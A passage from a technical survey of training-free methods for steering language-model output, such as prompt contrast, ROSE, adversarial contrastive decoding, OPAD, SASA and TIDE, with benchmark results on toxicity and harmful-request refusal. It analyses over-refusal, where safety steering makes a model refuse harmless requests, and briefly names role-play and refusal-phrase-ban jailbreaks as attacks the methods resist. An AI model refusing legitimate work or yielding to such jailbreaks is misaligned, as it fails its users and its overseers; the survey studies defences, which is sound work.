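They applied the inverse method to tweets from the Implicit Hate dataset, which labels each tweet with the message it implies, for example that immigrants are taking over or that they are inferior. The program calculated how likely each tweet was after each candidate message, using a strength of 0.5, and chose the message that made the tweet most likely. At a strength of 1, this would be ordinary generative classification.

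| Target of the tweets | Candidate messages | Context Steering | Asking a language model | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 2 | 82% | 50% | 88% |
| Immigrants | 3 | 47% | 37% | 64% |
| Muslims | 2 | 60.5% | 62% | 63% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time with two candidates and 33% with three. Context Steering clearly beat the direct question on tweets about Black people, but its advantage was smaller on those about immigrants and disappeared on those about Muslims. The task was also easier than moderation, because every tweet was known to be hateful and the program only had to choose between two or three meanings.

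In a second test, He and colleagues kept the implied message fixed and looked for the strength that best explained each tweet. These strengths matched three expert raters' judgements of the tweets' hatefulness more closely than did scores from asking a language model directly.

### Learned schedules in diffusion language models

The methods so far all use a fixed strength throughout generation. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (Zhou and Van de Cruys, 2026) varies the strength during generation in a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, usually beginning with the tokens it is most confident about. The prompt-contrast formula applies to every blank at every step.

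Zhou and Van de Cruys used LLaDA-8B-Instruct without changing its parameters. They trained a small separate network to choose among 13 strengths from 1 to 4 at each of 30 points. The network's inputs were how far generation had progressed, how confident the model was and whether the draft met the goal so far. It received a reward only for the finished text, based on control, fluency and, where relevant, preserving the meaning. They then averaged its choices over many runs to get one schedule for each task.

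The tasks were to write a sentence containing ten keywords, shorten a sentence to between 40% and 80% of its length, and reverse the sentiment of a review. The table shows control scores, with GPT-2 perplexity in parentheses:

| Schedule | Keywords | Length | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed strength | 71.4% (61.3) | 76.0% (301.9) | 32.8% (137.2) |
| Steady increase | 73.8% (62.0) | 85.4% (374.8) | 38.0% (301.3) |
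| Steady decrease | 66.2% (89.2) | 65.6% (396.5) | 27.0% (98.7) |
| Learned average | 74.6% (56.2) | 92.8% (205.6) | 40.2% (110.1) |

The learned schedules gave better control and lower perplexity than the best fixed strength on all three tasks. The improvement was largest for length. A fixed strength already turned positive reviews negative 99.0% of the time, so the main gain there was in perplexity, which fell from 184.7 to 145.2.

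For keywords and length, the learned strength rose in the first half of generation and then fell. For sentiment, it started high and declined. Zhou and Van de Cruys suggest that the model needs to establish the sentiment early, after which fluency can take priority. But a steady decrease in strength did badly at turning negative reviews positive, so the exact strengths must matter as well as the overall trend.

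The learned schedules had an advantage in the final test because their rewards closely matched its measures, although the test sentences were new. Training also needed a reward for each task, and success on sentiment was measured with a trained classifier, so the strength schedule again depended on labelled data, even though the prompts did not.

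## Prompt contrast on instruction-tuned models (2024 onwards)

On base models, plain instructions were a weak alternative to prompt contrast. In the PREADD experiments, instructing OPT-6.7B not to be toxic made its output more toxic. Instruction-tuned models usually follow instructions, and developers can give them standing instructions in a system prompt, which comes before the user's first message. For these models, prompt contrast is worthwhile only if it outperforms a good instruction by enough to justify running the model twice for every token.

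### How far plain instructions go

A system prompt alone can make a model's answers much safer. In *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024) put 200 harmful questions from DangerousQA to Alpaca-7B, a version of Llama 2 7B tuned on instructions but not on human preferences. ChatGPT judged 25% of the answers harmless without a system prompt, and 69% with one that asked for safe, honest and unbiased answers.

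Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict this. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDETOX*, put a short or a long safety text in front of prompts from ToxiGen. The table shows the share of prompts about people with disabilities for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic:

| Model | No safety text | Short text | Long text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
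| Falcon-7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Of the four models, the safety text helped only OPT-6.7B. All four are base models, so these results provide little evidence about instruction-tuned models.

In the other study, *ECO Decoding*, Shin, Kim and Ko (2025) steer the emotion of replies with trained classifiers, adjusting the strength at every token based on how uncertain the language model and the classifier are. For comparison, they simply asked Llama2-7B for a reply with a given emotion, and 76.3% of the replies had it. With their adjustment, FUDGE reached 81.0% and Director, which builds the classifier into the language model, reached 82.8%.

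Those two results came from DialoGPT, a much smaller model trained on conversations. When Shin and colleagues applied Director to Llama2-7B, it scored 75.4%, or 75.7% with the adjustment. The plain request did slightly better than the trained classifier on the same model.

Prompting did worse at controlling the purpose of a reply, such as asking a question or making a commitment. The prompted model succeeded 40.1% of the time, compared with 71.0% for Director on DialoGPT. When the prompt specified both an emotion and a purpose, the success rates fell to 58.7% for emotion and 29.6% for purpose, and the replies became less grammatical. The trained methods had an advantage here because they learned from the same labelled conversations as the classifier that scored the replies, whereas the prompt gave only the name of each category. The study is also weak evidence about instruction-tuned models,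 since "Llama2-7B" is the name of the base version.

### ROSE

Zhong and colleagues designed ROSE for models that already have a safety instruction. It runs the model once with the safe system prompt and once with a reversed one that asks for the opposite behaviour. The score of a candidate token *t* is:

score(t) = log P(t | safe prompt + text) − α × log P(t | reversed prompt + text)

The program always picks the token with the highest score. Suppose a user asks a harmful question, and the only possible first words are "Sorry" and "Sure". With the safe prompt, the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.4 and "Sure" 0.6, so it would comply. With the reversed prompt, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95. When α is 0.5, the rule divides each safe-prompt probability by the square root of the reversed-prompt one. After rescaling, "Sorry" has a probability of 0.74, so the model refuses.

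The rule ranks tokens in the same order as prompt contrast with a strength of 1/(1 − α), with the reversed prompt in place of the plain text. Zhong and colleagues used an α of 0.5 for written answers and 0.7 for multiple-choice questions, equivalent to strengths of 2 and 3.3. The rule stops working properly when α is above 1. Performance fell at α = 1.1, where a token given the same probability P by both prompts scores −0.1 × log P, which is highest for the least likely tokens.

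#### Safety results

Zhong and colleagues used six safety benchmarks. Two of them, SafetyBench and CValues, consist of multiple-choice questions, and the others ask for written answers. The table shows the percentage of safe or correct answers on four of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | 7B, reversed prompt | 7B, safe prompt | 7B, ROSE | 13B, reversed prompt | 13B, safe prompt | 13B, ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
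| DangerousQA | 24.0 | 69.0 | 76.5 | 18.0 | 71.5 | 85.0 |
| HarmfulQA | 36.8 | 66.7 | 75.5 | 26.4 | 60.3 | 74.3 |
| XSTest, unsafe questions | 63.0 | 76.5 | 88.0 | 47.0 | 74.5 | 85.5 |
| CValues | 64.1 | 68.8 | 72.5 | 80.9 | 83.2 | 85.3 |

Both models are versions of Alpaca. ROSE improved every score, but for the 7B model on DangerousQA, it added only 7.5 points to the 44 gained from the safe prompt alone. People who compared the two sets of answers to DangerousQA also preferred ROSE, by about the same margin as ChatGPT did.

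Models further trained on human preferences usually gained less. On CValues, Qwen-chat-7B went from 89.2% to 89.3% and InternLM-chat-7B from 85.3% to 85.9%. LLaMA2-chat-7B was the exception, rising from 75.8% to 79.6%.

General ability did not decline. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests, Alpaca-7B's win rate rose from 37.3% to 43.2%. This gain probably comes from the reversed prompt, which also includes instructions to give unhelpful and false answers, so steering away from it makes helpful answers more likely.

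#### The role of the reversed prompt

Zhong and colleagues wrote the reversed prompt in several ways and tested each on Alpaca-7B:

| Second prompt | CValues | SafetyBench, Chinese | SafetyBench, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 68.8 | 56.4 | 60.2 |
| No system prompt | 71.4 | 53.6 | 55.1 |
| Random words | 71.7 | 56.4 | 59.6 |
| Key words replaced by opposites | 72.1 | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| Fluent reversed prompt | 72.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 |

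On CValues, random words produced nearly 80% of ROSE's gain, probably because the first run already contains a safety instruction, and contrasting it with any prompt that lacks one amplifies that instruction. Random letters had also worked surprisingly well in self-debiasing, but probably for a different reason, since the description was the only text there that could specify what to avoid. On SafetyBench, only the prompts with opposite meanings helped, and the gains were about a point at most.

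### Adversarial contrastive decoding

If a sharper contrast works better, optimising the two prompts may improve on writing them by hand. In *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) optimised two "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers, like the prefix in CognacGen, and need not correspond to readable text. One encourages the model to refuse harmful requests, and the other encourages it to comply.

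ChatGPT wrote 100 harmless and 100 harmful training requests. A model without safety training then answered each request three times, once with a safe prompt, once with an opposite prompt and once with no prompt. ChatGPT labelled the 600 answers as refusals or compliance. The program optimised the safe prompt to make refusals of harmful requests more likely and compliance less likely. A third term in the objective rewarded ordinary answers to harmless requests, so that the prompt would not make the model refuse everything. For the opposite prompt, the program reversed the two goals for harmful requests and kept the third term. The optimisation took less than three minutes per model and left the model's own parameters unchanged.

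When the model generates text, the program combines the two runs as in ROSE, with α at 0.5. The table shows the share of harmless answers to 500 harmful requests from five benchmarks, according to ChatGPT:

| Model | Safe prompt only | Contrast with no prompt | Contrast with handwritten opposite | Two optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom-7b | 0.416 | 0.602 | 0.562 | 0.756 |
| Llama-2-uncensored-7b | 0.504 | 0.862 | 0.844 | 0.922 |
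| Llama-3-uncensored-8b | 0.720 | 0.912 | 0.856 | 0.986 |
| Guanaco-7b | 0.726 | 0.814 | 0.830 | 0.922 |
| Guanaco-13b | 0.786 | 0.852 | 0.886 | 0.940 |
| Vicuna-13b | 0.922 | 0.976 | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct | 0.924 | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.972 |

Optimisation helped the weaker models most. Vicuna-13b and Mistral-7b-Instruct already gave harmless answers more than 90% of the time, and optimised prompts did about as well as handwritten ones for them. Leaving out the system prompt in the second run worked about as well as using a handwritten opposite prompt (0.854 against 0.844 on average), which again suggests that contrast mainly amplifies the safe instruction.

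Zhao and colleagues also tried subtracting the run with the optimised harmful prompt from a run with no safety instruction. With this method, only 10% to 23% of the two uncensored models' answers on three benchmarks were harmless. These models probably tend to comply in both runs, so the difference between the runs does little to favour a refusal.

Attempts to get around safety training make an instruction-tuned model behave more like a weak one, and the method had a large effect against them. It raised Mistral-7b-Instruct's share of harmless answers from 21% to 75% under a role-play attack, and from 44% to 96% under an attack that forbids the usual refusal phrases.

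Learning soft prompts means the method is no longer zero-shot. Controlling a new attribute requires collecting and labelling examples of it, whereas a handwritten description can be adapted by changing a few words. The soft prompts are also specific to one model, and optimising them requires access to its parameters. Nobody can read them to check what they encode, which might be a general tendency to refuse instead of an ability to recognise harm.

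### OPAD

OPAD, introduced by Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, applies contrast to any principle that a person can put into words, such as "behave as if you are an experienced researcher". At each step, the program runs the model with and without the principle. A token's reward is the amount by which the principle raises its log-probability:

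r(t) = log P(t | principle + text) − log P(t | text)

Zhu and colleagues then look for the distribution that earns the highest average reward without moving too far from the ordinary prompted one. The number β sets the penalty for moving away. The solution is:

new P(t) ∝ P(t | principle + text) × e^(r(t)/β)

For example, suppose a principle of using poetic language raises the probability of "moonlight" from 0.05 to 0.2 and lowers that of "light" from 0.95 to 0.8. The new probability of "moonlight" is 0.35 with β at 2 and 0.54 with β at 1.

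The full formula also adds the previous token's reward, but that token is already chosen, so its reward is the same for every candidate and cancels out in the rescaling. The formula therefore reduces to ordinary prompt contrast with a strength of 1 + 1/β. Zhu and colleagues used a β of 1 for general tasks and 2 for personalised ones, giving strengths of 2 and 1.5.

Zhu and colleagues justify the reward by arguing that moving the model away from its unprompted behaviour brings it closer to what people prefer. This holds only if the unprompted behaviour is far from those preferences and the principle describes them well. They acknowledge that the first condition may not hold for helpfulness and safety, because instruction tuning has already taught the model both.

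#### Results compared with stating the principle

The most relevant comparison is with the same model when the principle is simply part of the prompt. Llama 3 70B judged which answer was better, and the remaining comparisons were ties:

| Model | Helpful and harmless dialogue: OPAD won / lost | Personalised answers: OPAD won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 32.5% / 24.8% | 30.3% / 22.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 43.5% / 27.5% | 56.0% / 7.5% |
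| Vicuna-13B | 46.8% / 25.3% | 46.5% / 15.3% |
| Vicuna-33B | 35.5% / 27.3% | 39.5% / 12.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 29.8% / 14.0% | 40.8% / 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.0% / 7.3% | 24.5% / 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.5% / 16.5% | 35.0% / 15.0% |

For general helpfulness and safety, OPAD won more than twice as often as it lost with the two smallest Llama models. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it won 19.5% of 400 comparisons and lost 16.5%, a gain so small that it could easily be chance. OPAD still improved that model's personalised answers, probably because a model that is already helpful doesn't write like a researcher or a poet unless asked. Zhu and colleagues concluded that OPAD suits mid-sized models, which can follow a principle but do so only partly.

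The particular contrast formula may not matter much. A method that adds the difference in probabilities instead of log-probabilities did slightly better than OPAD on personalised answers for the two smallest Llama models and worse for the largest. Generating 16 answers and choosing the best with a reward model also beat OPAD for Vicuna-7B on helpful and harmless dialogue, but it requires far more computation and training the reward model on human preferences.

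OPAD did worse on personalised answers when steering was stronger. It won 55.5% of comparisons and lost 7.3% with β at 2, but won 39.0% and lost 48.8% with β at 0.5, a strength of 3. Zhu and colleagues also warn that following a principle too strictly can make answers rigid and formulaic.

### System prompts and the plausibility threshold

Developers often need a model to follow many specific rules at once. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found an average of 5.1 such rules in system prompts from two public collections of chatbots. When they added up to 20 simple rules to the system prompt of an adventure game, success rates fell towards zero for all five models tested, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. A plain instruction is not always enough, even for a strong model of early 2025.

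They then applied classifier-free guidance to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, contrasting each conversation with the same conversation without its system prompt. They also added a plausibility threshold, which rules out any token less than a tenth as probable as the most likely token.

If the most likely token has a probability of 0.6, for example, the program discards every token below 0.06. Without this cutoff, nonsense tokens can be chosen because the ratio between two tiny probabilities is huge, which probably made PREADD's text degenerate at high strengths.

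Because the threshold depends on the probability of the most likely token, it keeps many tokens when the model is unsure and few when it is confident. This protects fluency but limits steering. If the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to "Sure" and 0.05 to "Sorry" in reply to a harmful request, the threshold removes "Sorry", and no amount of guidance can make the model refuse. Mu and colleagues found that the threshold improved results modestly.

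They compared guidance with further training on realistic system prompts. The training included DPO, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows success rates, with guidance at a strength of 1.5:

| Test | Original model | Original, guided | Trained model | Trained, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten requests that fit or break the rules | 51.9% | 54.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% |
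| Conversations full of unrelated tasks | 63.3% | 78.2% | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| Protecting a password | 55.4% | 59.8% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Precise formatting instructions | 66.6% | 75.5% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

Guidance clearly helped the original model with distracting conversations and formatting, but its gains on the other two tests were within the margin of error. Training helped more on every test, and guidance added almost nothing to the trained model. Contrast seems to make up for incomplete instruction-following, so it helps less as training improves. Mu and colleagues tested the reasoning models only without guidance, so it is unknown whether guidance would help those models follow long lists of rules.

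### Over-refusal

A method that makes refusals more likely can also make a model refuse harmless requests. ROSE amplifies the difference between the model's outputs under a safe system prompt and a reversed one, whether or not the model's caution is justified. Suppose someone asks how to kill time at an airport. With the safe prompt, a cautious model might refuse with probability 0.35 and answer with probability 0.65. If the probability of refusal is only 0.05 with the reversed prompt, ROSE raises it to 0.70.

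XSTest was designed to detect needless refusals. It has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous. Zhong and colleagues reported results only for the unsafe questions, so their experiments don't show how often ROSE refuses safe ones. The unchanged MMLU scores are weak evidence that it rarely does, since few exam questions sound dangerous.

Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent over-refusal with the third term in their training. They tested the models on only 100 ordinary requests, which were not chosen to resemble harmful ones. Guanaco-7b's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 92% to 85%, while the win rates of the two uncensored Llama models stayed the same or rose by one point.

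A model can score well by being too cautious, even on a test that includes legitimate requests. The password test used by Mu and colleagues averages success rates on three tasks: resisting attempts to gain access, keeping the password secret, and granting access to users who enter it correctly. A model that refused everyone would score 100% on the first two and 0% on the third. Its average of 67% would be higher than the original model achieved at any strength of guidance. The trained model scored 77.8%, which is too high to be explained by refusing everyone.

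### Computing cost, access and adoption

All these methods run the model twice per token. With OPAD, Vicuna-7B took 73 milliseconds per token instead of 37, while peak memory use stayed about the same. OPAD is faster than RAIN, which took about four times as long as normal generation, but slower than a plain instruction, which only adds a little text to a single run.

Contrast also requires the probabilities of all plausible next tokens under both prompts. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* that methods that intervene during decoding often need access to a model's internals, which rules them out for many closed models. Usually only the company that runs a closed model could add contrast, although anyone can write an instruction for it.

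According to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization*, published in May 2026, language-model services do not widely use classifier-free guidance. The paper gives no usage figures, and a company could use contrast without its customers noticing. The experiments still make the claim plausible, because guidance doubles the computation and helps well-trained models less. The extra computation alone does not explain the limited use, since image generators routinely use guidance despite it. The paper adds that guidance does not reliably improve answers from models that handle both images and text.

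Some researchers use contrast only during training, so that generating text afterwards takes only one model run per token. In *UNIDETOX*, Lu and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-2 XL on hate speech, generated text by contrasting the original model with this copy, and then trained other models on that text. For LLaMA2-7B, the share of disability-related prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 0.49 to 0.26, but the model's MMLU score also dropped from 41.7% to 36.3%. The method also depended on a labelled collection of hate speech.

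The May 2026 paper uses two prompts instead. During reinforcement learning, its program compares the model's predictions for a question with its predictions for the same question plus a request for a wrong answer. Tokens where the predictions differ most count more in training. This improved reasoning even though the model generated its answers without guidance.

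## Recognising attributes from internal states or with an outside scorer (2024 onwards)

Like prompt contrast, several newer methods don't change the model's parameters, but they also don't need a description of the attribute. Some detect the attribute from the model's hidden states, while others send the text to a separate scorer. All of them need labelled examples or an outside model at some point, including those described as needing neither.

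### SASA

SASA, the method introduced in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, turns a model's hidden states into a toxicity classifier. The program runs the model on about 2 million online comments that people have rated for toxicity and records the hidden state at the end of each one. It then calculates the average hidden state of the toxic comments, μ_toxic, and of the others, μ_other. It also calculates a matrix Σ, which describes how the numbers vary within the two groups. If both groups have a bell-shaped distribution with the same Σ, the best boundary between them is flat, and its direction is:

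w = Σ⁻¹ × (μ_other − μ_toxic) / 2

The boundary passes through the midpoint between the two averages. A text's margin is the distance from its hidden state to the boundary, and it is positive on the non-toxic side.

At each step, the program calculates the margin of the text with each plausible candidate token added. It converts these margins into shares that add up to one, with larger margins getting larger shares, and then reweights the tokens:

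new P(t) ∝ P(t | text) × e^(β × share(t))

In the "My boss is a" example, suppose the margin is 1 after "genius" or "pilot" and −1 after "moron". The shares are then 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. With β at 5, the probability of "moron" falls from 0.30 to 0.05, about the same drop as self-debiasing gives at λ = 10. With more candidates, each share is smaller, so β has to be larger. The paper used β values from 10 to 500.

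Strong settings can also outweigh the model's own probabilities for harmless words. In one printed example, the probability of "even" rose from 0.04 to 0.99 and that of "and" fell from 0.58 to almost zero.

#### Comparison with self-debiasing

The table shows results on the challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The toxicity score is the highest toxicity among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Perplexities are not comparable between models, because those for Llama-2-7B were computed with Llama-2-70B.

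| Model and method | Toxicity score | Share of prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large, unsteered | 0.883 | 0.976 | 6.9 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 0.380 | 0.394 | 14.3 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 0.263 | 0.243 | 23.5 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.433 | 0.427 | 13.6 |
| SASA, β = 300 | 0.297 | 0.269 | 15.2 |
| SASA, β = 500 | 0.267 | 0.236 | 15.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, unsteered | 0.870 | 0.974 | 5.3 |
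| SASA, β = 500 | 0.426 | 0.447 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unsteered | 0.727 | 0.892 | – |
| SASA, β = 500 | 0.234 | 0.171 | – |

On GPT2-Large, SASA and self-debiasing reduced toxicity equally at their strongest settings, but SASA raised perplexity much less. At milder settings, SASA had no clear advantage. Self-debiasing's result at λ = 10 falls almost exactly on a line between SASA's results at β = 100 and β = 300.

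The comparison may also be unfair to SASA. The toxic shares for self-debiasing, 0.394 and 0.243, nearly match the 39.4% and 24.4% that Morabito and colleagues found with the same model and strengths. But Morabito and colleagues counted one continuation per prompt, and the worst of 25 continuations should be toxic much more often. If the SASA paper also counted only one continuation for self-debiasing, SASA's real advantage is larger than the table shows.

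SASA reduced the toxicity score by 68% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 51% for Llama-2-7B. The paper suggests the reduction was larger for the Instruct model because the hidden states of an aligned model may contain more information about toxicity. This is plausible, but the two models also come from different generations, and the paper did not test the base version of Llama 3.1.

The labels probably helped SASA's scores as well. The comments came from a Jigsaw competition, and Jigsaw's Perspective scored the output, so the boundary and the scorer may share biases. SASA also treated every comment with a toxicity rating above zero as toxic, even if few raters had objected to it.

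SASA took 3.1 hours on Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.9 hours without steering. RAD, a 2023 method that trains a small GPT-2 to score unfinished text, took 5.6 hours. SASA's classifier stopped improving at about 500,000 comments, so the full 2 million were unnecessary.

#### When SASA stops working

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, re-ran SASA at two temperatures. Temperature controls how predictable sampling is. At 1, the probabilities are unchanged. At 0.1, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two tokens become about 0.98 and 0.02.

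At a temperature of 1, GPT2-Large with β at 100 had a toxicity score of 0.448, close to the originally reported 0.433. At 0.1, SASA barely worked because its adjustments were too small to change the model's nearly certain token choices. Setting β to 500 reduced the score from 0.591 without steering to 0.557. Results also varied by model. For Qwen3-4B at a temperature of 1, SASA with β at 100 lowered the score only from 0.589 to 0.558.

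### Contrasting the layers of one model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers and normally predicts from the last one. Applying the same final calculation to an earlier layer shows what the model would have predicted there. *DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) steers text by contrasting predictions from different layers.

Their program first looks for the "toxic layer", where the hidden states for a safe and an unsafe answer differ most. The "safety layer" is the one whose predictions differ most from those of the toxic layer, and the "hallucination layer" is the one whose predictions differ most from those of the last layer. The program combines the three and divides the model's ordinary probabilities by the result:

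B(t) = P_hallucination(t) − P_safety(t) + P_toxic(t)

new P(t) ∝ P_last(t) / B(t)

A plausibility threshold removes unlikely tokens. Taken literally, the formula can produce negative values, which are not valid probabilities. If the three probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, for example, B is −0.2. The procedure also doesn't fully check that the layers match their names. It chooses the safety layer only for being different, so an early layer with almost random predictions could qualify.

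DSCD's first mode finds the toxic layer using a safe and an unsafe answer to each new request. The second mode always uses the layer that the first mode chose most often, so it needs these pairs of answers only in advance.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on SafeEdit, a set of harmful requests that includes jailbreaks. A trained classifier judged the answers. In the first mode, DSCD raised the average share of safe answers from 42.1% to 57.9% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and from 57.5% to 65.9% for Llama2-7b-chat. DINM, which edits the model's parameters, reached 95.2% on Llama2-7b-chat. On harmful questions without a jailbreak, DSCD lowered Qwen2's share of safe answers from 76.3% to 69.6%. Dong and colleagues did not compare DSCD with self-debiasing or prompt contrast.

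### Adjusting the input with an outside scorer

In their paper's title, Saglam and Kalogerias describe their method, TIDE, as working "without Training or Learning Anything". TIDE trains nothing new, but it depends on a trained toxicity classifier, which was Perspective in their experiments.

TIDE changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. It adds small random changes to them, generates a continuation for each changed version and scores it with Perspective. If the original continuation scores 0.8, and one change lowers this to 0.6 while another raises it to 0.9, TIDE moves the embeddings towards the first change and away from the second. It repeats this up to ten times but stops as soon as a continuation scores below 0.5. The changes are so small that the nearest token to each embedding is always the original one, so the prompt reads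 the same when converted back into words.

On the challenging prompts, with GPT2-Large at a temperature of 0.1, the results were:

| Method | Toxicity score, worst of 3 | Share of prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.591 | 0.639 | 4.1 |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.334 | 0.321 | 6.6 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.209 | 0.120 | 5.5 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.003 | 5.5 |

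The near-zero toxic share is unsurprising, because TIDE keeps searching until Perspective's score falls below the same cut-off that defines a toxic continuation. To check for the effect of this overlap, Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the text with Detoxify. At similar perplexity, TIDE's toxicity scores were still lower than RAD's, but only slightly (0.114 versus 0.121 for GPT2-Large, and 0.123 versus 0.127 for Llama 3.1-8B).

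The TIDE experiments did not include self-debiasing. The most similar method in the table is Toxification Reversal (2023), which compares the model's hidden states after toxic and non-toxic prefixes and steers away from the toxic direction. Another useful baseline would have been to generate many ordinary continuations and keep the one with the lowest Perspective toxicity score, because TIDE also had many chances to find a good continuation. On GPT2-Large, it averaged 3.17 rounds with nine continuations each.

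All this searching takes time. TIDE needed an average of 9 seconds per prompt with Llama 3.1-8B, compared with 1 second for RAD.

In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) applied the same approach to five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. They replaced Perspective with OpenAI's moderation service and used its highest score among 13 kinds of harm. The method removed nearly all the answers that the service flagged, usually within two rounds, but the same service was again used both to guide the search and to judge the results. On 210 harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks, the moderation scores did not rise. This is weak evidence that the answers stayed useful, since an unhelpful refusal would also score low.

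### Value-filtered decoding

The methods above can alter text that would have been harmless anyway. Einbinder and colleagues designed value-filtered decoding to limit how often this happens. Like FUDGE, it relies on the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, here safety. This probability is called the value, V.

At each step, the program samples a token as usual and accepts it if the value of the extended text is at least a threshold *c*. Otherwise it tries other tokens. Accepted tokens keep their original relative probabilities, so a text whose value never falls below *c* comes out unchanged.

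#### The bound on unnecessary changes

If *p* is the probability that the model's ordinary answer to a prompt is safe, and V is known exactly, then:

share of safe texts altered ≤ [c / (1 − c)] × average of [(1 − p) / p]

The average is over prompts, with more weight on those that lead to more safe texts. If *p* is 0.9 for every prompt and *c* is 0.3, the filter alters at most 4.8% of the safe texts.

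The proof uses the odds that a text will end up unsafe, (1 − V) / V. Suppose half of all texts begin with word A, after which 90% are safe, and half with word B, after which 50% are safe. Overall, 70% are safe, so the odds start at 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. Among the texts that turn out safe, 64% begin with A, after which the odds of an unsafe ending are 0.11, and 36% begin with B, after which they are 1. Weighted by these shares, the odds again average 0.43.

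This holds at every step, so the odds cannot often become large in texts that turn out safe. With *c* at 0.6, the program intervenes when the odds exceed 0.67, which by a standard inequality happens in at most 0.43 / 0.67 = 64% of safe texts. In the example, the filter rules out B and alters only 36% of safe texts, so the bound can be quite loose.

Self-debiasing has no such bound because it doesn't estimate whether the finished text will be harmful. It penalises any word that the description makes more likely, even when the text is almost certain to be safe. A penalty that changes the chosen token only 2% of the time still alters about a third of 20-token texts.

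#### Estimating the value

In practice, V is unknown, so Einbinder and colleagues trained a small network to estimate it from the model's hidden states, using 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 answers each. The labels came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted with a detailed definition of an unsafe answer. For example, any slur made an answer unsafe, even if it was mentioned only to condemn it. After the researchers revised the prompt to improve agreement with people, the model agreed with them on 256 of 280 examples.

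An estimate can be wrong, which invalidates the bound. Einbinder and colleagues restored a guarantee by running the network on several hundred texts known to be safe and recording its lowest value for each. To alter at most 5% of safe texts, the program sets the threshold *c* so that slightly fewer than 5% of these lowest values fall below it. The guarantee holds even with a poor network, provided that the safe texts resemble later ones, but a poor network requires a lower threshold, which catches less harm. The score could also come from a prompted yes/no question, although they did not try this.

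The guarantee limits unnecessary changes but does not prevent harmful output. In two printed examples, about Molotov cocktails and crack pipes, the filter turned a safe answer into an unsafe one.

On three datasets, filtering raised the share of harmless answers from 76–86% without steering to 92.5–93.5%. Controlled decoding, which makes tokens with higher values more likely instead of filtering, reached 79.5–90.5%, though at the mildest strength tested. The Llama model that supplied the training labels also judged these answers.

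Einbinder and colleagues then added random noise to the value estimates. When the noise was twice as large as the typical variation within a text, between 87.5% and 94.5% of answers generated with the filter were still harmless. They present this as robustness, but it could also mean that part of the improvement comes from rejecting tokens more or less at random, as with the random letters in self-debiasing. The experiments did not include self-debiasing or prompt contrast.

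### Safety guidance for text diffusion models

Text diffusion models fill in many positions at once, so methods that judge one next token at a time do not carry over directly. SAD, a method from 2026, steers such a model away from a collection of 500 to 1,000 unsafe texts. At each step, the program compares the unfinished draft with these texts and uses the closest matches to predict what an unsafe text would contain at each position. It then applies this correction:

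safe prediction = plain prediction + β × (plain prediction − unsafe prediction)

Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the draft will become unsafe. At some position, the model gives "moron" a probability of 0.3, and the estimate from unsafe texts is 0.6. The model's 0.3 is a weighted average of the safe and unsafe predictions, with weights of two-thirds and one-third, so the safe prediction must be 0.15. The formula gives this result when β is the odds that the draft is unsafe, here 0.5.

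Calculating these odds exactly would require comparing the draft with most of the model's training data at every step, so SAD instead uses a rough estimate multiplied by a hand-tuned constant. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Tokens Strike Back* that SAD therefore offers no guarantee in practice.

Yusuf and colleagues' own method, SADDER, averages the model's hidden states separately for harmful and safe answers, then applies the correction only at positions whose hidden state is closer to the harmful average. They report a better balance of safety, quality and speed, but SADDER needs examples of harmful and safe answers in addition to SAD's unsafe texts. Prompt contrast needs neither the example answers nor the unsafe texts, and the work on learned schedules showed that it also works with diffusion models.

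### When satisfying a classifier does not change the text

Steering with internal states can fail even when the classifier indicates success. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) trained models to write from a code, a short list of numbers representing the desired attributes. One part of the model computes the code from a text, and classifiers identify the attributes from the code.

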